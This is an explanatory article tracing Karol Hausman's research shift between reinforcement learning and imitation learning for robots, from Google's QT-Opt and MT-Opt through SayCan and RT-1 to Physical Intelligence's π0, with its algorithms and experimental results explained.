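# Karol Hausman on reinforcement learning versus imitation from demonstrations

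## Two ways to teach a robot, and who Karol Hausman is

Factory robots mostly repeat movements that an engineer programmed in advance. This works for welding the same car door all day but not for folding laundry, because no two shirts land on the table in the same shape. Robotics researchers have therefore increasingly trained neural networks to turn camera images into movements. These networks can learn in two ways. In imitation learning, people perform the task with the robot, usually by remote control, and the network learns to reproduce their actions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the robot attempts the task itself, something scores the results, and the network learns to do more of what scored well.

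Karol Hausman has worked with both reinforcement learning (RL) and imitation for about a decade. His emphasis has shifted twice, first from RL on fleets of robots at Google to large-scale imitation of human demonstrations, and then to RL applied on top of imitation. These shifts could mean that he changed his mind and then changed it back, or that his aims stayed the same while the data, models and algorithms improved.

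Hausman grew up in Poland, studied in Warsaw and Munich, and finished a doctorate in computer science at the University of Southern California in 2018. The older papers on his website are about drones that calibrate their own sensors and robots that push objects to see them better. A lecture by Sergey Levine, a robot-learning researcher now at Berkeley, convinced him to abandon the direction of his doctorate and switch fully to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, according to the episode notes of The Generalist, which interviewed him. His Google Research profile, *Karol Hausman*, lists a 2017 internship at DeepMind; he told Dawson (2023), in *Trojan Trio Make Waves at Google DeepMind*, that Google itself had twice turned him down as an intern. He joined Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups, straight after his doctorate and stayed on when it became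 part of Google DeepMind. While at Google, he was also an adjunct professor at Stanford, where he co-taught a course on deep RL. In 2024 he co-founded Physical Intelligence with Levine, Stanford's Chelsea Finn and others to build models that can run any robot on any task, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) names him as its chief executive. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, relays a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $1 billion.

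### Copying a person

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through the task while a computer records, many times a second, what the robot observes (camera images, the angles of its joints, perhaps a written instruction) and the command the person sends (move the gripper two centimetres left, close it). A recording of the task from start to finish is called a demonstration, and a data set consists of many demonstrations split into pairs of observations and commands.

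The network under training is the policy, the function that turns observations into robot actions. Training feeds it a recorded observation, takes the action it outputs, and compares that with what the person did. A common measure of the gap, the loss, is the average squared difference:

loss = average over all recorded pairs of (predicted action − person's action)²

The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole data set many times. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same kind of procedure used to train a network to label photographs. It has a known problem when people do a task in more than one way. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the action with the smallest average squared error goes straight into the cup. More elaborate versions therefore predict a probability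 for each possible action instead of one average.

The loss does not measure whether the task succeeded. A policy can match the demonstrators very closely on recorded observations and still drop the cup, because it was trained only on observations from a person's attempts and has to act on observations from its own when the robot runs alone. A small slip puts the gripper somewhere no demonstrator ever left it. The policy has no example to follow there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong as well.

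A policy that errs on 1% of steps and cannot recover from an error would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power 100). It would complete a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would raise the success rate to 90% for the 100-step task, but only to 37% for the 1,000-step task. Tobi Springenberg, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, says in *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a January 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview with him and Hausman, that fifty steps on the company's robots last a second or two. At that rate, a thousand steps take well under a minute.

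The example overstates the risk of failure in that real policies recover from many errors, as when a gripper misses a sock and closes again. But it also treats errors as independent, when one slip tends to bring on the next, and this understates the risk. Whether a cloned policy can do a long task depends mostly on how well it recovers, and demonstrations by skilled operators contain few mistakes and so few examples of recovery.

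A policy that copies well also copies the demonstrator's faults. Springenberg's example is a robot that made espresso and pressed down the ground coffee so hard that it nearly lifted itself off the table. The people who recorded the demonstrations had focused on getting the grounds flat and had not worried about force. People are also usually slower and more hesitant when they work through a remote control than with their own hands, and training teaches the network to reproduce that too. More demonstrations of the same kind do not help, because the network already copies them accurately and the faults are in the demonstrations themselves.

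### Learning from outcomes

In RL, the robot instead receives a numerical reward after each step. In the simplest arrangement, the reward is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 at every other step. The robot is trained to maximise its return, the sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the attempt, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma), slightly below 1, once for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a success 50 steps away adds about 0.61 to the return and one 200 steps away about 0.13. A policy that succeeds sooner therefore has a higher return, which gives RL an incentive for speed that behaviour cloning lacks.

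The policy is the same kind of object as before, and may even be the same network, but RL adds a way to tell which of its actions to reinforce. Suppose a robot fails to lock the filter holder into a coffee machine after 600 steps. Most of those steps were fine, but a few in the middle, when the wrist turned to a bad angle, ruined the attempt. The final reward of 0 doesn't distinguish the bad steps from the good ones. In the Sequoia interview, Hausman calls this the credit assignment problem, which means working out which actions mattered for success and what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

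The usual answer is a value function, a learned prediction of how well the rest of an attempt will go from the present moment. For a situation *s*, under the current policy, it is the expected return:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | starting from s ]

Here E means the average over the many ways things could go, and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards from this step onwards. The advantage of an action *a* then measures how much better the action turned out than the value function had predicted:

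A(s, a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where *r* is the reward for that step and *s′* is the situation the action led to. Say the value function puts the chance of locking in the filter at 0.8. The wrist turns, and from the new angle the prediction is 0.5. No reward has arrived yet, so (ignoring the small discount) the advantage is −0.3, and training makes that turn less likely in that situation. The robot did not have to wait for the end of the attempt to get a usable signal.

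A value function is itself a network that needs training. One way is to collect many attempts, mark each as a success or a failure, and train the network to predict the mark from any point in the attempt. Another is temporal difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the reward just received plus the prediction one step later. At first, only the last step's prediction is trained on a real outcome, but repeated updates carry that information back to the first step.

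Hausman uses the term RL more broadly than many people do. In the Sequoia interview, he complained that listeners tend to equate it with a few specific methods, particularly ones that learn only from the current policy's own fresh attempts. He said that "to me, RL is more of a problem definition". In this sense, RL is the problem of getting more reward, and any method that solves it counts. Two projects a few years apart can therefore both be RL and have almost no techniques in common, so a return to RL need not be a return to the old algorithm.

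The distinction between online and offline RL comes up throughout his work. In online RL, the robot keeps practising during training, and the results of each attempt are used to improve the policy before it tries again. Offline RL learns only from a fixed store of recorded experience, much as behaviour cloning does, but it can handle failures in that store differently. If half the recorded attempts went wrong, a policy that cloned them all would learn the bad half too, whereas offline RL can use the recorded outcomes to favour the good actions. It can even join the good opening of one failed attempt to the good ending of another.

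Offline RL has its own weakness, though. The value function has to estimate the value of actions that aren't in the recorded data, and some of those estimates will be too high. A policy trained to maximize value will favor those actions. In online RL, the robot would try them and the results would correct the estimates, but offline RL has no new data to correct them with.

### What practice costs on a real robot

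A program that learns chess by RL can play millions of games overnight, but a robot arm makes one attempt at a time, in real time, and nearly all of its early attempts fail. If random movements complete a task once in 10,000 tries, and each try takes a minute, the robot will need about a week of nonstop practice, on average, to get its first reward. Until then RL has nothing to reinforce. Demonstrations are the obvious remedy, since a policy cloned from them that succeeds even one time in five gives RL many successes to reinforce from the first hour.

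Between attempts, somebody also has to take the block back out of the bowl. On TalkRL, a podcast about RL, Hausman said in 2022 that his team at Google needed tasks that could reset one another, so that the robots could keep going without people. Putting a block in a bowl and taking it out would be such a pair. The tasks also had to be varied and worth learning, and he said that at a certain scale, thinking them up became a bottleneck, which he had not expected when the project began.

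Someone or something also has to judge success. In a game the rules define success, but judging a folded shirt takes a person or a second network that has learned to recognise a well-folded shirt, and that network will sometimes be wrong.

Simulation would avoid most of this, and for walking robots it largely has. Hausman said in the 2026 interview that handling objects is different because a walking robot mainly needs a good model of its own body, which engineers can build once, while a robot that handles objects needs a model of how everything it touches will react. He had not seen simulated practice work as well for handling objects. This is a reasonable account of the record so far, though his company has bet on real-world data.

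| Method | What it needs | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | People who can do the task well by remote control | Errors compound; speed and skill stay close to the demonstrators' |
| Online RL | Robots that can practise, resets, a judge of success | Robot hours; almost no reward until the policy sometimes succeeds |
| Offline RL | A large store of attempts, with their outcomes | No way to test an action missing from the store |

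Which row looks best depends largely on a laboratory's resources. A laboratory with many idle robots and few operators will lean towards practice, while one that can pay operators and has a model large enough to learn from what they record will lean towards copying.

### How his own view can be known

Hausman's name is on dozens of papers about both methods. They are good evidence of what his teams built and measured but mostly weak evidence of what he personally believed, though somewhat stronger where he is one of a handful of lead authors. His colleague Ryan Julian told Dawson that "research is a team sport", and many of these teams were large. RT-X, a 2023 project to pool robot data, had over 170 authors by Hausman's count. The papers on RT-1 and RT-2, two of Google's robot models, list their authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who argued for what. On the paper for SayCan,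 a system that pairs a language model with a robot, all 43 names carry the asterisk that conventionally marks an equal contribution.

Talks and interviews are better for that purpose, as long as each statement is credited to the right speaker. Springenberg gives much of the technical explanation in the Sequoia interview, and Hausman shared the TalkRL episode with Fei Xia, a Google colleague. What Hausman said in 2022 about work then under way is a more trustworthy record of his reasons than the tidy history of the field he gave in 2026, when he was a chief executive with a product to explain.

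Hausman's publications and his own account both suggest that he has used the two methods alongside each other, rather than simply switching from one to the other. His publications include a 2016 RL paper on regrasping objects, a 2017 imitation paper, and the 2019 paper *Relay Policy Learning*, which combines the two. When TalkRL's host asked in 2022 how his team had taught its robot its skills, he said that they used both behaviour cloning and RL, and that which one worked better kept changing.

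## Reinforcement learning on robot fleets at Google

In the *QT-Opt* paper, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) used RL to train seven robot arms to pick objects out of bins. Hausman is not among the paper's eleven authors, but his own large RL projects at Google all built on its algorithm.

### Grasping with QT-Opt

Each arm worked over a bin and saw it through one camera mounted behind its shoulder. At every step, the robot chose a small movement and rotation of the gripper and whether to open it, close it or end the attempt. It got a reward of 1 if it finished with an object held above a set height, and lost 0.05 for each step before that. Ted Xiao, a colleague of Hausman's, says in his Stanford lecture *Robotics and Imitation Learning* that the team called this kind of set-up the "arm farm". He recalls that the bins had sloping sides so that objects would roll back in, but some mornings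 there were still objects all over the room.

QT-Opt trains a single network, called a Q-function. This is a value function that takes a proposed action as well as the current situation. Given a camera image and a possible gripper movement, it predicts how the attempt will go if the robot makes that movement and then acts as well as it can. For each recorded step, training moves the prediction towards a target:

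target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over all next actions a′

As before, *r* is the reward and *s′* the next situation. The target is calculated using the best next action, whatever the robot did, so the network can learn from attempts by much worse policies. The first data came from a hand-written script that succeeded 15% to 30% of the time.

Finding that maximum is hard because a gripper can move in infinitely many ways. Many algorithms train a second network, the actor, to output the action that the Q-function, or critic, would score highest. Instead of using an actor, QT-Opt samples 64 actions, scores them, keeps the best six, samples 64 more around those six, and picks an action from the result. The robot runs this search at every step, and training uses the same search to compute the targets.

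The robots made 580,000 grasp attempts in about 800 robot hours, spread over four months. A policy trained offline on those attempts picked up objects it had never seen 87% of the time. Another 28,000 grasps, made while training continued, raised this to 96%. An earlier Google system had reached 78%. Kalashnikov and colleagues suspect that the extra practice helped because it corrected over-optimistic predictions, the usual weakness of offline RL. The robots also learned tricks nobody had programmed, such as knocking over a ketchup bottle to get a better grip.

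On TalkRL in 2022, the host asked Hausman why his team used QT-Opt when other algorithms could also control a robot from images. He said they had tried many, and that algorithms compared differently at large scale than on small benchmarks. He found QT-Opt stable, saying "it just optimizes things quite well, and it usually works". Actor-critic methods were much more fragile in his experience. He suspected this was because the actor and critic change together during training, so each learns from the other's mistakes, whereas QT-Opt's search procedure stays the same throughout. He added that this was not the final answer. It's a practitioner's judgement, though the 2018 paper had also given instability as the reason for leaving out the actor.

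### Twelve tasks at once

Half a million attempts is a lot for one skill. Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021), in *MT-Opt*, tried to reduce the number needed per skill by training one network on many tasks. The paper lists Hausman last of eight authors and marks him as one of three equal contributors, so it is better evidence of his own thinking than most.

The team measured performance on twelve tasks, all with plastic food and a divided plate. One was to lift any object, seven were to lift a particular object (such as the carrot or the sausage), and four were to put a lifted object on the plate, anywhere or in a given section. The Q-function was much like QT-Opt's but took the task's number as an extra input.

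The team trained another network to detect success from images of how attempts ended. People filmed about half an hour of examples for a new task, pairing successes with near misses such as food beside the plate. They then labelled images from the robots' attempts, for a total of about 5,000 images per task. On images from a robot whose images weren't used in training, the detector reported a false success at most 2% of the time, though for one task it missed 10% of real successes.

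The team ran seven robot arms as close to round the clock as it could, using a motorised hinge to tip the objects back into their starting bin. Data from easy tasks also helped with hard ones, since a robot told to lift any object would sometimes lift the carrot, which was a harder task. The team collected about 800,000 attempts over 16 months, with interruptions from Covid and a move to another laboratory. Hausman and Chebotar (2021) report a total of 9,600 robot hours in *Multi-Task Robotic Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, a post on Google's research blog.

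The task of lifting any object accounted for 635,000 attempts, while most other tasks had under 12,000. MT-Opt therefore reused attempts across tasks. For example, a lifted carrot counted as a success for "lift the carrot" and a failure for "lift the banana". Sharing every attempt with every task made results worse, because a task's informative failures were outnumbered by irrelevant ones. The team instead shared attempts only within two groups, lifting and placing, and rebalanced each training batch so that every task had equal weight and a fixed ratio of successes to failures.

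MT-Opt succeeded 89% of the time at lifting any object, against 88% for a QT-Opt policy trained on that task alone. The blog post reports a much larger gap on the rare tasks, 50% against 1%, but the 50% includes placing tasks, which the single-task policies could not attempt because none of them had learned to pick the object up first. On the four rarest lifting tasks, which both could attempt, the averages work out to about 40% and 1%, still a very large gain on tasks with only 5,000 or 6,000 attempts each.

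Rebalancing seems to have helped more than sharing. One network trained on all twelve tasks averaged 32% without either. Rebalancing alone raised the average to 55%, and sharing within groups added just three more points, although it helped more on the rare tasks (from 42% to 50%).

Another experiment tested the value of failures. A policy trained only to lift the sausage, with 12,000 successes and 4,600 failures, succeeded 3% of the time. MT-Opt had the same successes plus a great many failures from other tasks, which behaviour cloning would have to discard, and it reached 39%. Some of that improvement may have come from learning twelve tasks in one network, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the failures.

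MT-Opt also learned new tasks fairly quickly. After less than a day of practice by the seven robots, it could pick up a cloth 70% of the time and cover an object with it 44% of the time. A policy trained on the new data alone managed 33% and 5%. With more practice, MT-Opt reached 92% and 79%. Hausman and Chebotar mistakenly call these last two figures "zero-shot", meaning without any training on the task, but the paper reports them after some 30,000 attempts at the new tasks.

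Someone still had to think of each new task, film it and label it. Hausman's complaint that inventing tasks had become a bottleneck came from this project. He told TalkRL that the team was constantly discussing what to add, and that engineers and researchers used to choose new skills by sitting down, thinking and perhaps voting. He also disliked identifying tasks by number. Picking up a carrot and picking up a cucumber are nearly the same task, but labeling them task 1 and task 2 gave the network no indication that they were similar.

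### Any outcome as a goal

*Actionable Models* (Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list of tasks with goals that the user specifies with photographs. It reused the MT-Opt recordings, with no new data for its main policy, and treated every situation the robots had reached as a possible goal. The Q-function becomes Q(s, a, g), the predicted chance of reaching goal *g* after taking action *a* in situation *s*. If a robot tried to place a carrot on a plate and dropped it beside the plate, training could use the attempt as a successful example of reaching the goal "carrot beside the plate".

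This relabelling makes every example a success, and a network trained only on successes can predict success for everything. On the real robots, a policy trained this way never completed a task. The algorithm therefore adds artificial failures. For each recorded step, it picks actions that the network currently scores highly but that the robot did not take, and trains their values towards zero. This is deliberately pessimistic, since some of those actions would have worked, but it counters the tendency of offline RL to overestimate the value of actions missing from the data.

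The authors also wanted the robot to reach goals that no single recording led to. They cut a recording short at some step, paired it with a goal *g* drawn at random from the whole data set, and set the final reward as follows:

reward = 1 if the last situation is *g*; otherwise Q(last situation, last action, *g*)

Suppose one recording ends with a carrot in the gripper and another starts there and ends with the carrot on the plate. From the second recording, the network learns that a carrot in the gripper can reach the plate, and the formula passes that value back through the first recording. Without this step, called goal chaining, success at placing objects in containers fell from 66% to 8%.

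*Actionable Models* reports that robots using the full method grasped the right object in 92% of 50 trials and moved objects to within five centimetres of their target positions in 74%. In simulation, the method beat behaviour cloning with the same kind of goal images on all four tasks, but the paper does not make that comparison on real robots.

Hausman remembered the project on TalkRL as "kind of a big moment for us", and said that goal images were much closer to what the team wanted than task numbers. They were still an odd way to give orders, because in the tests somebody had to arrange the objects, photograph them and then move them away so the robot could put them back. People also can't use a photograph to make a general request, such as for any carrot in any kitchen. The 800,000 attempts came from robots practising the original twelve tasks, so the range of goals still depended on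 tasks people had already invented, even though they no longer had to name each goal.

### Demonstrations and the data sponge

Hausman also worked on imitation in the same period. In *AW-Opt*, Lu, Hausman and colleagues (2021) asked whether one algorithm could start from demonstrations and then improve through practice. They described the strengths and weaknesses of imitation and reinforcement learning as complementary.

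QT-Opt could not simply start from demonstrations, because they nearly always succeed and a Q-function can't learn what to avoid from successes alone. An existing method called AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic) clones recorded actions, weighting each by exp(A/λ), where A is the action's advantage and λ controls how steeply the weight rises. This gave it a reasonable start from demonstrations, but when it began to practise, its many failures overwhelmed the few good examples.

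AW-Opt combines QT-Opt and AWAC. It trains a critic much as QT-Opt does, with half of each batch drawn from successful attempts. It also trains an actor by AWAC's weighted cloning, but only on successful attempts, so that early errors in the critic can't make the actor worse than plain behaviour cloning. During practice, the critic's search controls about 80% of attempts and the actor controls the rest. Without the success filter, performance in a simulated test fell to zero as soon as practice began.

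They ran two comparisons on real robots. In the first, the task was to lift any object, using recorded attempts that included either successes only or both successes and failures. In the second, the task was to pick compostable rubbish out of a mixed bin, starting from 300 demonstrations.

| Method | Lifting, successes only | Lifting, successes and failures | Compostables, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
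| QT-Opt | 0% | 61% | 0% |
| AWAC | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| AW-Opt | 53% | 58% | 49% |

QT-Opt still did slightly better when it had failures to learn from, but only AW-Opt could handle both kinds of data. The compostables result is weaker evidence for practice on real robots than it looks, because all of that practice was in simulation. Lu and colleagues wrote that running three algorithms online in the real world would have taken too long. Hausman preferred QT-Opt partly because it had no actor, but he had helped to put one back in order to use demonstrations.

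In December 2021, a month after the AW-Opt paper, he gave an invited talk at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He is the sole author of the abstract, so it is the clearest statement of what he wanted at the time. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Data Sponge*, Hausman (2021) observed that supervised learning had generalised remarkably well by training on large, diverse data sets. RL methods, he wrote, "remain fairly limited in terms of diversity of data they can effectively utilize", which made them hard to apply in open-ended settings such as real-world robotics. He wanted to make RL a better "data sponge". AW-Opt's table has two examples of the problem, one algorithm that couldn't learn from successes alone and another that failed once the data included failures.

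He therefore planned to repair RL. But he judged methods by how much varied data they could absorb, and by his own account supervised learning already met that standard. Behaviour cloning, a form of imitation, is supervised learning, and according to Xiao the team chose imitation in the spring of 2022.

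## The turn to imitation: SayCan, RT-1 and π0

SayCan, which Google's robotics researchers published in April 2022, used imitation to move the robot and RL to help decide what it should do next. A large language model can suggest sensible steps for a request such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?", but it doesn't know what the robot can do or what is in the room. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, therefore made the language model choose from a list of skills the robot had already learned. On TalkRL, Hausman put the list at about 300 instructions, and Xia explained how the system scores each one:

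score = P(skill's description | request and steps so far) × P(success | skill, current situation)

The language model gives the probability of the skill's description, and a value function gives the chance of success. Suppose someone has just told the robot about the spill and no sponge is in view. "Find a sponge" might get 0.6 from the language model and 0.9 from the value function, which multiply to a score of 0.54. "Pick up the sponge" might get 0.3 and 0.1, for a score of 0.03. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, adds it to the list of steps, and scores all the skills again, until the language model gives "done" the highest probability.

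Hausman said that his team had used behaviour cloning to train every policy running on the real robots when the SayCan paper came out. The value functions were trained in simulation, with images altered to look more like photographs. This was a sensible split, because a value function needs examples of failure, and these are easy to collect in simulation. He presented the choice as still open, saying that his team was "constantly comparing the different methods". SayCan could also use skills trained by RL or written by hand, provided that each came with an estimate of its chance of success.

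He was most surprised that a better language model improved the robot "for free". When the team replaced a model of 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) with one of 540 billion, many planning mistakes disappeared without any change to the robot. He also hoped that requests from office workers would show which skills to add next, so that engineers would no longer have to invent tasks. But a better language model could not fix the robot's physical skills, which he called "the bottleneck for the entire system".

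### The decision of spring 2022

On TalkRL, Hausman divided his work into generating data, finding algorithms that could absorb it, and improving the models. He said the algorithms had long been the bottleneck. Language researchers had found the transformer, a network design that absorbed data very well and kept improving as they gave it more text. His team had been looking for an equivalent in robotics, and he didn't mind whether it was offline RL, imitation or something else. By the summer of 2022 he thought many algorithms could absorb quite a lot of data, and he suspected the next bottleneck would be "data generation itself".

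Less than a year earlier, in his data sponge talk, he had described RL's trouble with diverse data as the problem to solve. In the podcast, he held methods to the same standard but now thought some were close to meeting it. He did not say that imitation had won, and he worried that the field was losing some of its diversity of ideas. He advised academic labs not to jump on the "hype train".

Xiao gave the fullest account of the decision in his Stanford lecture. He recalled that some of the team's methods had stalled at 50% to 70% success on real robots, while others worked only with a particular kind of data, such as demonstrations alone or fresh attempts by the current policy. Both complaints fit the published results. MT-Opt averaged 58% over its twelve tasks, and in the AW-Opt experiments some algorithms did badly with the wrong mix of data. The team was open to any method that could exceed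 90% and would improve with data the team could practically collect. After a few months of thought, it chose multi-task imitation learning, in which one policy learns from demonstrations of many tasks. According to Xiao, this reached the 90% target with enough care and kept improving with more demonstrations.

Xiao called the choice near-term and an "existence proof" that something worked, though it was expensive. He hoped to bring RL back later, perhaps as offline RL, and described himself as "an RL person at heart".

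The decision was also less sudden than it sounds. The team spent 17 months collecting demonstrations for RT-1, the robot model it published in December 2022, so it must have started by July 2021, several months before Hausman's talk. Xiao acknowledged that they had been collecting demonstrations for a while before they committed to RT-1. Having many successful demonstrations probably made imitation easier to choose, since they are ideal for behaviour cloning and nearly useless to QT-Opt.

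Xiao also credited Hausman with a principle he called the "bitter lesson 2.0". The original bitter lesson, from the RL researcher Richard Sutton, was to prefer methods that improve with more computing power. Hausman's version was to prefer methods that benefit from better foundation models, the large models that companies pre-train on broad data, because those models will keep improving. SayCan is a clear example. The principle allows for RL, but behaviour cloning is a convenient way to follow it, because predicting a person's next action is much like predicting the next word, and a model trained to do one can be trained further to do the other. When a student asked how to tell in advance which methods would benefit, Xiao said he had no good answer.

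### RT-1

In *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer by behaviour cloning. The model receives the six most recent camera images and a written instruction, such as "place water bottle upright". An image network, adjusted by the instruction so that it can pick out relevant details, turns each image into 81 tokens, lists of numbers describing parts of the image. A small network then condenses these to eight tokens per image. The transformer takes all 48 tokens and outputs an action. The whole model has only 35 million parameters because it had to choose an action three times a second.

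Each action consists of 11 numbers. Seven control the arm and gripper, three control the wheeled base, and one determines whether the robot moves its arm, moves its base or stops. RT-1 divides the range of each number into 256 bins and predicts a probability for every bin. The loss is:

loss = − average over recorded steps of log P(bins containing the person's action | images, instruction)

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to what the person did. Because the model predicts probabilities, it doesn't average left and right routes around a cup into one that hits the cup. Xiao said the bins also replaced QT-Opt's search over continuous actions, which he had found very sensitive.

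Operators recorded about 130,000 successful demonstrations with 13 robots, mostly in mock-ups of office kitchens. The data covered 744 instructions, but 713 of them were for picking up, moving or placing an object, so there were far fewer kinds of movement than instructions.

RT-1 succeeded on 97% of the instructions it had seen in training and 76% of those it had not. Gato, an earlier transformer model, scored 65% and 52%, and BC-Z, the cloned policy used in SayCan, scored 72% and 19%. The paper's introduction applies the 97% figure to more than 700 instructions, but the test covered only about 200 of them. The unseen instructions were new combinations of familiar verbs and objects. For instance, RT-1 might have been trained to pick up a can and to move an apple, but never to pick up an apple. In new kitchens or on new surfaces, its success rate fell to 59%.

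All these models learned by imitation from the same demonstrations. The comparison is good evidence for RT-1's design, but it doesn't show whether RL would have done better with the same robots and the same 17 months.

RT-1 also made SayCan better at long tasks. On 15 requests of about ten steps each, SayCan with RT-1 completed 67% in a kitchen like the training area and 67% in a very different one. With BC-Z, it completed 53% in the first kitchen and 13% in the second.

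Hausman had predicted that data would be the next bottleneck, and Brohan and colleagues tested what kind of data mattered. They made smaller training sets for RT-1 by capping the demonstrations per task, and a narrower one by removing the quarter of tasks with the fewest demonstrations. The last column averages the results of the tests with new instructions, added clutter and new backgrounds.

| Training data | Share of demonstrations | Seen instructions | Harder tests |
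|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| At most 200 per task | 51% | 71% | 50% |
| At most 100 per task | 37% | 55% | 46% |
| At most 50 per task | 22% | 59% | 29% |
| A quarter of tasks removed | 97% | 86% | 54% |

Removing a quarter of the tasks, but only 3% of the demonstrations, lowered success on the harder tests by 19 points. Removing half the demonstrations lowered it by 23. Brohan and colleagues concluded that diversity mattered more than quantity. That is plausible for new situations, but they tested only one narrower set of tasks, and on seen instructions, removing data lowered success more than removing tasks did. The rise from 55% to 59% with less data also suggests that differences of a few points are noise.

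The experiment closest to Hausman's idea of a data sponge reused recordings from QT-Opt. The researchers added 209,000 successful grasps by the old robot arms, which looked and moved differently from the new robots. On a bin-picking test with the new robots, success rose from 22% to 39%, while performance on the original kitchen tasks fell by only two points. Training on the old recordings alone gave 0%. Xiao said he had never seen another architecture, or another learning method such as RL, learn from such different sources. Imitation could now use recordings that RL had produced, but behaviour cloning had to leave out the failures, which were about two thirds of the QT-Opt robots' some 600,000 attempts.

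Brohan and colleagues listed imitation as RT-1's first limitation, writing that it "may not be able to surpass the performance of the demonstrators". Hausman was one of the paper's three contacts, and its contributions list credits him with evaluation, infrastructure, leadership and writing. That limitation is the main argument for returning to RL, and he put his name to it when imitation was working best.

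### Q-Transformer

The team seems not to have given up on RL in 2022, because *Q-Transformer* came out in September 2023, nine months after RT-1. *Q-Transformer* (Chebotar, Vuong and colleagues, 2023) used a transformer for offline RL, with both human demonstrations and attempts that robots had made by themselves. Hausman is the fourth of its 25 authors, after two lead authors who share equal credit, so he probably didn't lead the work.

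Q-Transformer divides each dimension of the action into bins, much as RT-1 does, and predicts values for one dimension at a time, whereas QT-Opt sampled actions. With RT-1's 11 dimensions and 256 bins per dimension, it would compare 2,816 values instead of about 3 × 10²⁶ possible combinations. The transformer could then learn values by temporal difference updates from data that included failures as well as successes.

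Chebotar and colleagues report that Q-Transformer outperformed both imitation learning and earlier offline RL methods on a large set of real robot tasks. Hausman had asked for something very close to this in 2021, an RL method that could absorb varied data. That month, Lambert (2023) wrote in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* that he saw Google's methods "converging in some ways". The 2022 decision had changed which method the team relied on, but some of its members, including Hausman, were still trying to make RL work at scale.

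### π0

In July 2023, Google introduced RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA). The team took a model with billions of parameters that already understood images and text, and trained it on RT-1's demonstrations to output robot actions as numbers (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). RT-2 could move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, though she appeared nowhere in the robot data, and Hausman recalled in March 2026 that "that was the moment where it clicked for us".

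Physical Intelligence, the company he then co-founded, built its first model, π0, on the same idea and trained it entirely by imitation. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) wrote in *π0*, citing QT-Opt among others, that earlier projects had often let robots collect their own data, which was practical for simple tasks such as grasping but did not produce more dexterous behaviour. Hausman is one of the paper's 24 authors, so this reasoning is more the company's than his own, but it directly explains why people had to supply the data. A robot that practises from scratch may eventually pick up a shirt, but it is very unlikely to fold one by chance.

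π0 starts from PaliGemma, an open model with 3 billion parameters that Google had pre-trained on images and text. This backbone processes the camera images and the instruction. Black and colleagues added an "action expert", a smaller set of 300 million parameters that processes the positions of the robot's joints and produces its movements. It outputs 50 actions at a time and can control a robot at up to 50 actions per second, compared with RT-1's three.

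RT-1's bins are coarse for delicate work, so the action expert uses flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into actions in small steps. To train it, the algorithm takes the person's next 50 actions, *A*, and an equally long list of random noise, *ε*. It mixes them in a proportion *τ* between 0 and 1:

mixture = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The network sees the mixture, the value of *τ*, and the robot's current observation *o*. It learns to predict the direction from the noise to the person's actions:

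loss = average of ‖v(mixture, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

Here *v* is the network's prediction. (The paper prints the target as *ε − A*, but its procedure for generating actions only works with the opposite sign.) Suppose that in one movement the person moved the gripper 10 centimetres, and the noise is −2. Halfway between the noise and the movement, the mixture is 4 and the correct direction is 10 − (−2) = 12. Following that direction for the remaining half adds 6, which gives the original 10.

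When the robot runs, π0 starts from fresh noise and takes ten such steps. The loss is an average squared difference, like the simple one that sends the gripper into the cup, but here the random start selects between the demonstrated routes. Once the partly formed actions lean towards one route, the network's predictions move them the rest of the way to it, so different starts can lead to the left or to the right.

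### Broad data, then good data

Black and colleagues collected about 10,000 hours of demonstrations on seven kinds of robot, covering 68 broadly defined tasks. Earlier studies of dexterous tasks had typically used ten hours or less. The team also added public data from other laboratories, which made up 9% of the training mixture. To keep laundry tasks from dominating the mixture, they weighted each combination of task and robot by *n*^0.43, where *n* is its number of examples. A combination with 100 times as much data as another therefore counted only about seven times as much.

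After this broad pre-training, the model was post-trained on a smaller set of careful demonstrations, from five hours for the simplest tasks to 100 or more for the hardest. The reasoning was that the broad data, though less polished, includes the mistakes and corrections that skilled demonstrations lack. Pre-training teaches the model how to recover from mistakes, and post-training teaches it to work fluently when nothing has gone wrong.

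Before any post-training, the researchers tested π0 on five tasks, including folding a shirt and clearing a table. It beat two earlier robot models, OpenVLA and Octo, on all of them, even when they cut its training to 160,000 steps, no more than the other models received. π0 scored nearly perfectly on shirt folding and the easier version of table clearing. The scores gave credit for partial success and were averaged over only ten attempts per task. OpenVLA also couldn't output several actions at once, which put it at a disadvantage in fast, delicate work.

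The benefit of pre-training was clearest on long tasks such as folding laundry from a bin, assembling a cardboard box and packing eggs. Some of these took up to 20 minutes. The researchers compared the full recipe with pre-training alone and with training only on the careful demonstrations. The full recipe did best overall and scored more than half the available points on every task. This supports using both kinds of data, but it doesn't show that pre-training helped by teaching the robot to recover from mistakes.

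As with RT-1, these tests compared π0 only with other models trained by imitation. No comparable RL policy existed for box assembly or laundry. π0's results were strong evidence that imitation could get a robot to do such tasks at all.

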